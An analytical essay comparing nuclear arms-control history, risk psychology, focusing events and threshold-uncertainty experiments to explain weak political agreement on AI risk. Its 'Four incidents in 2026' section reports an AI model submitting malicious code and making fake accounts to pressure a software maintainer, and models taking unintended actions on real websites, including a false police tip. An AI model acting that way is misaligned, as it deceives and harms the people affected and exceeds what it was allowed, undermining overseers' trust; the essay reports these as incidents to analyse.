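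American support for international control was also weak. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union needed twenty years to build a bomb, and a joke in Washington held that the Russians could not deliver one in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Officials who thought the Soviets were that far behind saw little reason to trade away the American monopoly. Democrats supported international control more than Republicans did, partly because Congress was also fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home, and Republicans sided with the military in both debates.

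Even after seeing the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, people disagreed about what kind of problem the bomb was. The US Army thought it might help slow a Soviet advance, Winston Churchill thought it could keep the Soviet Union in check, and others thought it had made war suicidal.

When the plan came to a vote in December 1946, ten countries supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. They think better-informed policymaking would not have saved the plan. They particularly emphasize the conflict between transparency and security, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans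 would have exposed the Soviet Union to an unacceptable risk. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Their evidence is still strong against the idea that a vivid danger was enough to produce agreement.

### Party conflict in Washington

Nuclear policy was more partisan than the large Senate majorities of the Cold War might suggest. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy accused Eisenhower's Republican administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made this "missile gap" easy to believe. Secret spy flights had given Eisenhower reason to doubt it, but he did not want to publish their findings. By September 1961, American intelligence put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The accusation was worth making because voters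 in both parties feared a Soviet attack, and it led toward building more missiles rather than toward an agreement.

After the first agreements to limit strategic weapons in 1972, a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee published *The Baruch Plan*, a study whose foreword expressed the hope that the plan's failure would offer lessons for the next round, SALT II. President Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed that treaty in June 1979. It would have limited each country at first to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers. Critics said it left the Soviet Union with an advantage in heavy missiles, and it was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone the vote, and it never took place. Nixon had revived the Non-Proliferation Treaty within months of an invasion, but Carter lacked the hawkish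 reputation that Kreps and colleagues consider so useful to a president. Both governments nevertheless said they would observe the SALT II limits, and the United States did not renounce them until 1986. The treaty therefore had some success as an agreement between states, even though it failed to win cross-party agreement.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty had allowed. President Clinton signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it on October 13, 1999, by 48 votes to 51, when it needed 67. Four Republicans voted for it and no Democrat voted against it. Opponents argued that other countries could hide very small tests, and that the United States might one day need to test its aging warheads to check that they still worked. The dispute was over whether a ban would make nuclear war less likely, and opponents could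 make both arguments while thinking such a war as terrible as the treaty's supporters did.

In December 2010 the Senate approved New START by 71 to 26. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, according to To Vima's *New START nuclear treaty set to expire raising global concerns*. Thirteen Republicans supported it, a third of those who voted, whereas 91 percent had supported the INF Treaty in 1988. President Obama had promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex, mostly to win over Senator Jon Kyl and other Republicans, but Kyl still voted no. Earlier presidents had also used weapons spending to win support for treaties, but this time, despite the large sum, the treaty passed with only a few votes more than it needed.

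### The agreements run out

The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. By early 2024 several other agreements were also in trouble. Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) described arms control as being at a low point.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. On-site inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and in 2023 Moscow halted them because of American support for Ukraine. Even so, the US government had "high confidence" that Russia was not exceeding the limits on a large scale, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump at first said this sounded "like a good idea", but by January he was content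 to let the treaty expire and said "We'll just do a better agreement," according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). No new agreement has replaced the treaty so far. Michigan Public (2026) quoted NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, as saying there were "no more guardrails" on the size of the two arsenals.

The Trump administration wants a future agreement to include China. The US Defense Department estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and will have 1,000 by 2030. China has never joined an agreement limiting such weapons. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, repeated Reagan's line that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the declaration "useful but woefully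 insufficient" and noted that the nuclear powers had used the same sentence in 2022 and have had a formal dialogue since 2010. The day after the summit, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to think formal talks would begin soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its 191 members have struggled to agree on anything new. They review it every five years or so, and in May 2026 a review conference ended without a joint document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on stating that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The 2022 conference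 failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and the 2015 one over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

At the 2026 conference, the five recognized nuclear powers cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, which shrank from thirteen pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the draft lost passages on a successor to New START and on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The delegations did not agree on measures, though the president of the conference, Do Hung Viet, said they shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons "even if we differ on how to reach that goal".

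### Other explanations for the successes

*Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025), written by Boudreaux and colleagues for the research institute RAND, compares the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As Hatz summarizes its argument, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of the bomb. On this explanation, their shared interest mattered more than their shared horror of the weapon. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* likewise describes the two superpowers as tacit partners.

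Mutual vulnerability explains well why agreement failed in 1946 but later became possible. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946 and saw Baruch's plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. By the late 1960s each country could destroy the other, so a limit no longer left one of them defenseless. Mutual vulnerability may be necessary for such agreements, but it is not sufficient, since the United States and Russia are just as vulnerable to each other today and have let their last nuclear arms limitation treaty expire.

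Having only two dominant powers also helped. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could limit their missiles without asking anyone else. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that this model can work with three nuclear "peers" and names polarized politics in the Western democracies as a further obstacle. When the United States proposed multilateral talks this year, a Chinese official replied that China had no interest in them. Still, the American and Russian arsenals remain several times larger than China's, and the two countries could have kept their own limits for another year, as Putin proposed. China's growth made the United States less willing to do so.

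Government control of the weapons, a third possible explanation, cannot explain why agreement came and went, because governments had that control in 1946 and still have it. But control let governments carry out the treaties they signed, and it may be a condition for agreement that AI lacks. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that nuclear-style governance may suit dangerous AI if the AI takes substantial resources to acquire and use and has physical assets that governments can monitor and control.

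Satellites are probably the main reason the limits on missiles came when they did. From August 1960, American satellites photographed Soviet territory, which made it possible to count missile silos without sending inspectors into the country. This eased the conflict between transparency and security that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The 1972 agreements relied on this surveillance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and the missile agreement limited launchers rather than warheads, which satellites could not count. Satellites explain less about the test ban of 1963, since governments already had other ways to detect explosions in the atmosphere. They also do not explain the recent failures, because surveillance is better now than it was in 1972.

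### What visibility can explain

Hiroshima had already been bombed in all of these years, so the bombing cannot by itself explain why governments agreed in 1963 and 1972 but not in 1946 or 2026. Fading memory is a plausible explanation for the later failures, since by 1999 few senators thought about nuclear war very often, but it does not explain the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946. Visibility could still have been decisive if people must also see the danger as a danger to themselves. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb. Americans did not expect to face a Soviet one for years, and Stalin does not appear to have feared the American one much. If so, photographs of someone else's city may not be enough to bring about agreement.

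Visibility and mutual vulnerability are also hard to separate. A government that doubted the bomb worked would not have felt vulnerable to it, and after 1945 nobody had to argue that it worked. The destruction of two cities helped turn international control from a physicist's memorandum into American policy in under a year. Visibility helped at the beginning of the process, by getting proposals onto the agenda and giving rival governments a sentence they could all sign, as they did again in Shenzhen. But the limits on weapons depended on whether each side thought a particular deal was safe and worth having.

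The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima is therefore only part of why agreement on AI is difficult. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in collective restraint. A visible disaster might bring that about sooner, but Hiroshima did not do so for the superpowers in 1946.

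## How people react to sudden and gradual dangers

People judge a danger by more than how many people it has killed or is likely to kill. Psychologists have measured this since the 1970s, and some of their findings help explain why nuclear war frightened people more than AI did. But they have also found that people usually fear an invisible, poorly understood danger more than a familiar one, which should make AI very frightening.

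### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study in which people rated 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine scales. These included whether the risk was voluntary, whether the harm was immediate or delayed, and whether it killed people one at a time or many at once. Ratings on several scales were correlated, so the nine scales could be reduced to two main dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high for dangers that feel catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable. Unknown risk is high for dangers that are new, have delayed effects, and are poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed.

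In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with about 80 Americans recruited online. Participants who judged risk gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64, behind only handguns at 77 and ahead of motor vehicles at 50, although cars kill far more people. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed, and dread had become more influential.

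That list included neither nuclear weapons nor AI. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) described a larger set of 81 hazards, in which nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread. For AI, an early comparison comes from Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019), a survey of how Americans saw 100 public risks before ChatGPT existed. Nuclear war ranked 7th for worry and 21st for the priority people gave to preventing it, and nuclear meltdowns ranked 29th and 49th. AI ranked 90th for worry, between landslides and train accidents, and 88th for priority, between benign tumors and nanotechnology. Respondents ranked nuclear war 98th for deaths, so they worried about it despite knowing that it had not killed many people recently.

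AI's obscurity did not make it frightening in that survey, though Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* lists invisibility, novelty and uncertainty among the things that increase fear. AI's usefulness may be part of the reason. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), research on many technologies finds that people tend to see the useful ones as safer. Voters may use AI to write letters, but they have no everyday use for a warhead. Usefulness does not seem to explain everything, however, because Americans' concern about AI has not fallen as they have taken up chatbots. About half of adults now use them, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

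### Pictures, numbers and trends

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named "availability". Friedman's respondents ranked homicide 9th as a cause of death, when it was actually 28th, and air pollution 63rd, when it was 6th. News stories about murders can point to a victim and a culprit, but air pollution kills through heart and lung disease, and nobody can tell which patients would otherwise have lived.

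People can picture nuclear war from the photographs of Hiroshima. The dangers of AI that are easiest to picture come from films or from people's own work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could "just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on Interstate 35, and named job loss as his main concern, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. People losing control of an AI system is much harder to picture.

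Large numbers of victims do not make up for the lack of a vivid image. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" for survivors of Hiroshima who stopped feeling in order to keep functioning. Slovic uses it more broadly to describe how people's feelings fail to grow with the number of victims. For *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic let people donate up to five dollars they had just earned. People who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced the average donation to $1.43.

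Numbing should affect warnings about both technologies, since "everyone dies" is equally hard to feel for either. But opponents of nuclear testing could also point to individual victims, such as the Hiroshima Maidens and the Lucky Dragon crewman who died. AI has had a few similar cases. In September 2025 the parents of two teenagers who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots testified before a Senate subcommittee, and the next month California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. But those deaths concerned a particular product and particular users, so they did not make the risk of extinction easier to feel.

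Leaders are prone to the same psychological biases as voters. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI systems could amplify human blind spots in a nuclear crisis and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

People may also avoid thinking about extinction because it involves their own death, but this would apply to nuclear war too, so it cannot explain much of the contrast between the two risks. Terror management theory holds that people push thoughts of death away and then cling more tightly to the values of their group. In a 1989 experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues had 22 judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set bail at $455 on average, and the others at $50. If the theory is right, warnings of extinction could make voters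 more loyal to their own parties. The evidence for it has weakened, however, since 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants failed to reproduce another of its classic results in *Many Labs 4* (2022).

People's poor intuition for exponential growth is more specific to AI. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew by a constant factor and asked them to extend it. It was "not unusual" for two-thirds of the answers to be below 10 percent of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to people first did not help. If an ability doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times its original level after ten years. Someone who expects each year to add as much as the first will predict 11 times the original level.

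A single atomic bomb was already terrible in 1945, so people could fear it without extrapolating. The case for worrying about AI usually depends on what later systems will do. Someone who judges the danger by today's chatbots may be underestimating exponential growth, a mistake Wagenaar and Sagaria documented. That person may also be right if progress slows, since people's tendency to make this mistake is not evidence that a particular trend will continue.

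### What makes an event move the agenda

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997), using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear plant accidents. He describes an event that can focus attention as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated in one place or group of people. The public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time.

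Officials and companies usually know more about a hazard than anyone else and can choose how to present it. A sudden event temporarily removes that advantage. Groups that already wanted a change can then cite the event as proof that the existing policy has failed, while their opponents try to keep the issue narrow, for example by blaming one careless person.

Political agreement can follow a sudden accident, as it did after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, but in August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, and no one in either chamber voted against the final version. The spill killed seabirds and otters rather than people, yet AI legislation has not come near the cross-party agreement that followed it.

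Birkland found that only some disasters have this effect. An organized community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better policy, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes. Nuclear power accidents gave two entrenched camps more to fight about. So an AI disaster could produce a law quickly if legislators had already done most of the work on it, or it could intensify an existing quarrel.

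Slow harm rarely meets Birkland's conditions. People who lose work gradually may not know that the same thing is happening to others. Officials see the statistics first, if anyone does, and can attribute them to other causes. The political scientist John Kingdon described another route in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which officials conclude from an indicator, such as a death rate or a price, that they have a problem. The strontium-90 in St. Louis baby teeth was such an indicator. But that route depends on people trusting the measurement, and economists still disagree about how much AI has affected employment.

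### Four incidents in 2026

AI developers and governments disclosed several incidents in 2026 that met some of these conditions.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment. The event was rare and suggested that worse could happen, but it had one target, and the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The main documented response was two technical investigations.

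On October 9 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. A false tip is easier to picture than malicious code, and Fortune gave the case a separate headline. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Later in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). The commission had opened its investigation in the summer, so the October report cannot have started it but may have added to it.

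The third case is a trend. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Some of those breaches may not have involved AI. The FBI issued a warning on December 5. Each attack had a separate victim and got its own small news story. The British agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. That advice is probably sound, but it makes the problem seem like something for IT departments to handle.

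Also on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The companies had told the US government first, and on December 2 the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Birkland's account does not cover this case very well, because experts and officials had the information to themselves and began acting on it before there was any public attention.

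Specialists responded to these incidents most quickly. They investigated, changed a procedure or brought forward a technical deadline, none of which required legislators of rival parties to agree. Media attention does not seem to have depended much on harm. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September, for example, was widely read although it was a warning rather than an incident.

### Whether worry has risen

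Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
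| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the one-sentence statement about extinction came out the following May. There was no AI disaster in those months. The most likely explanation is that people could try ChatGPT and saw the publicity around it, although the survey had no question about why they had changed their minds.

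The overall figure has been flat since then, but concern has risen among the young. The share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 42 percent in 2023 and 55 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. In the same age group, 73 percent now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61 percent in 2024. Among employed Americans of all ages, 27 percent worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier, according to Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Gallup, 2026). These increases concern a gradual harm, and no single event can explain them.

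Pew's question does not measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The latest survey took place in June 2026, before the July test and the incidents that followed, so it cannot show whether these events had any effect.

AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders wrote that the risk of AI evading human control was becoming "a more pressing concern". They may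 be right, but a single poll can't show whether concern has increased over time.

### Worry and priority

People can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without giving anything up. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters in a YouGov poll agreed with the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question did not ask them to sacrifice anything for this priority or limit how many others they could have.

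AI ranks lower when people weigh it against other issues in an election. In an AP-NORC poll of October 8 to 12, 2026, 85 percent of adults counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Other pollsters found the same issues on top. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important, and Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' leading concerns.

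Members of Congress may have had even less reason to think AI would decide their elections. In the spring of 2026, only 6 percent of senior congressional staffers put AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The staffers were guessing voters' top three issues, while AP-NORC let people name as many as they liked, so the gap between 6 and 35 percent does not show that AI became much more important to voters over the summer. Still, 35 percent is not negligible, given that Americans once ranked AI beside benign tumors.

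The gap between worry and priority also exists for nuclear war, which ranked lower for priority than for worry in Friedman's survey. Someone may think nuclear war would be the worst thing that could happen and still vote based on the price of groceries, because she has to pay for them this week.

### Whether politics must wait for a disaster

The Exxon Valdez spill and the figures on voters' priorities both support the view that political action must wait for a disaster. Congress left the problem of oil spills unsolved for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez spill, although everyone involved knew about it. Legislators whose staff tell them that AI hardly matters to voters have little reason to spend a year on a difficult bill. On this view, the incidents of 2026 were too small, and a serious law will pass only after voters have seen people die.

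In 1987, Slovic gave a reason to doubt this. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, yet it led to stricter regulation and enormous costs for the nuclear industry. He argued that even a small accident can have large consequences if it happens in a system people do not understand, because they take it as a signal of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may change much less, because people think they understand trains. AI is unfamiliar enough for small but strange incidents, such as a machine giving a false tip about a murder, to work as signals.

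So far, though, the evidence that small incidents have changed politics mostly concerns officials and companies. The FTC's investigation and the early move on cryptography both came without a disaster. Public worry had reached its current level by 2023, before any of these incidents. Even within the industry, decisions are hard to trace to particular events. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay.

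Waiting for an AI disaster would also be a poor plan, because a disaster might not bring agreement, just as the bombing of Hiroshima did not bring agreement on nuclear weapons in 1946. Politicians could still disagree about whether to restrain the technology or use it to build better defenses. If the danger accumulates gradually, as Kasirzadeh describes, they would be acting too late.

Data centers have become an election issue without any disaster. EconoTimes reports that 72 percent of adults in a September Quinnipiac University poll opposed building an AI data center in their community, and that Tamilla Triantoro, a professor there, said "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." Kiley and colleagues found that 61 percent of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 8 percent like it. Construction takes years, but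 the neighbors know that it affects them and where to complain. They may be worried about their electricity bills rather than about losing control of AI, in which case a politician can satisfy them by having the company build somewhere else.

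## Why an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation

Governments that fear the same catastrophe still have to share the cost of preventing it. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) concluded that their willingness to do so depends heavily on whether they know where the threshold for catastrophe lies. Fear of crossing a known threshold can hold a treaty together without any other penalty, but when the threshold is uncertain, each government has a reason to do less than its share, even if all of them agree that the catastrophe would be terrible. Barrett was writing about climate change, but the argument applies to any danger that several states can only avoid together.

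### Ten states and one disaster

Suppose ten states can each spend up to 20 units on restraint, such as burning less coal or delaying a dangerous technology. They all know that a disaster will happen, and each will lose 30 units, unless they spend 100 in total. If each spends 10, no state has a reason to change course. Cutting even one unit would trigger the disaster and lose a state 30, while stopping altogether would save it only 10.

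It is also stable for every state to spend nothing. One state can spend at most 20, so if the other nine spend nothing, it would be wasting its money. The states therefore still have to coordinate, but a treaty can help, because each state wants to do its part once it expects the others to do theirs. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. If the ten states spend 100 units in total, the chance of disaster is one half, and cutting one unit raises it by one percentage point. Disaster costs each state 30, so a state that cuts one unit raises its own expected loss by 0.3 and the group's by 3. But the state saves 1, so it cuts. The other nine have the same incentive, and spending falls until disaster is certain and each state loses 30. If each had spent 15, the total would have reached 150, removing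 the risk at half the cost. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If each state had an equal chance of losing 20 or 40 in the disaster, a state that fell one unit short of a known threshold would still save 1 and lose 30 on average.

A little uncertainty about the threshold is also harmless. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *R* units, a state that makes a one-unit cut saves 1 but expects to lose 30/*R*, so the cut leaves it worse off as long as *R* is below 30. The ten states could cooperate if they knew the threshold was between 90 and 110, but not if it might be anywhere from 80 to 120.

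### The laboratory experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of the game, and nobody told them it was about climate. Each player had €11 to buy poker chips on the group's behalf, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Players also had €20 that they could not spend, so that nobody would owe money at the end.

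Each player first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, knowing that neither was binding, and then decided how much to give. In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips. In the other versions, the loss was uncertain (from €10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (from 100 to 200 chips), or both were. After the players had contributed, a volunteer spun a computerized wheel to determine the uncertain values.

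Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used the same game with narrower ranges. They calculated the widest range at which cooperation should still be stable:

*φ* = *X* / (*c* − *b*)

Here *X* is the loss, *c* is the price of an expensive chip and *b* is what each player gets back from any chip. With a loss of €15, a price of €1 and a return of 5 cents, the limit is about 15.8 chips. Cooperation should therefore survive a range of 10 chips and collapse at a range of 20. These are the results from both papers:

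| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce contributions. Groups that knew the threshold gave about 151 chips on average when they also knew the loss and about 156 when they did not. When the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 and the loss was €15, players proposed an average target of 166 chips but then gave 77. Each player would have gone home with €30 if everyone had given everything, compared with €16 if nobody had given anything.

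Two groups failed even though they knew the threshold, each because one player gave far less than pledged. So even under the best conditions, one defector could ruin the result for the nine other players.

The change between a range of 10 and a range of 20 is striking, but there were only ten groups in each condition. At 145–155, six of the ten groups were not certain to avoid the loss, but each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. No group at 140–160 avoided the loss. The two papers report identical results for a threshold of 150 and for 100–200, both with a €15 loss, so the second paper probably reused those data from the first.

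The students played for small sums, and they knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that experiments of this kind treated uncertainty as a known probability distribution. Nobody can specify such a distribution for AI, and it is unclear whether that makes cooperation harder. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some studies in which groups did better when they knew the odds and others that found no significant difference.

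Warnings about an uncertain catastrophe can still be useful. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players cooperate less when a threshold is uncertain than when they know it, but more than when there is no threshold.

### What AI experts disagree about

For AI, a unit of restraint might be a delayed training run or some computing power left unused. Nobody knows how many units would be enough. Experts also disagree about whether a catastrophic threshold exists, which is a deeper uncertainty than any in the laboratory experiments.

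Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate stopping the development of superintelligence, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building it would kill everyone. If every government believed this, agreement might be easier than in the ten-state game, because each would expect to destroy itself by building superintelligence. A state would then have no reason to cheat unless it thought it could stop just short of the fatal point or control what it had built. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a "normal technology", governments have much less reason to look for such a point, and a state that holds back for fear of superintelligence is giving up benefits for nothing. It may still want to regulate ordinary harms.

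Numerical estimates of the risk are just as far apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, from more than 95 percent for Yudkowsky to less than 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyzed 1,321 researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question from the group AI Impacts about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, but the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

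Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among people. A legislator's aide who asks a few chatbots could easily get that impression.

The ten-state game roughly illustrates why the spread matters. Suppose the states agree that the threshold, if it exists, is 100 units, but they are not sure that it exists. A state spending 10 units will stay in the agreement only if the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss is at least 10 units. At a chance of 95 percent, the loss has to be only slightly larger than what the state spends. At 5 percent it has to be 20 times as large, and at 0.01 percent, 10,000 times. Someone who counts human extinction as the loss may think it is large enough even at 0.01 percent. But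 multiplying the estimated chance by a very large loss will not persuade a government that considers the estimate baseless.

The laboratory finding that uncertainty about the size of the loss does not weaken cooperation applies only partly to AI. When the threshold was known, a player could gain at most €5.25 by giving nothing instead of 15 chips, so even the smallest possible loss, €10, was reason enough to cooperate. No player had reason to think the loss might be close to zero, whereas some AI experts think the loss from AI might be.

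The players also had no reason to disagree about the odds. If only some of the ten states believe in the threshold, five believers can still reach 100 units by spending their full 20 each, and each would rather do that than lose 30. With six skeptical governments, an agreement would fail even if the threshold were real and the other four knew exactly where it was, because those four could spend at most 80 units between them.

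Surveys of researchers show where they disagree, but the surveys differ so much that people can cite them for opposite conclusions. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked what worried them most, only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. In the same survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It cites a 2023 survey in which a minority of respondents, 38 percent, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at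 all tasks.

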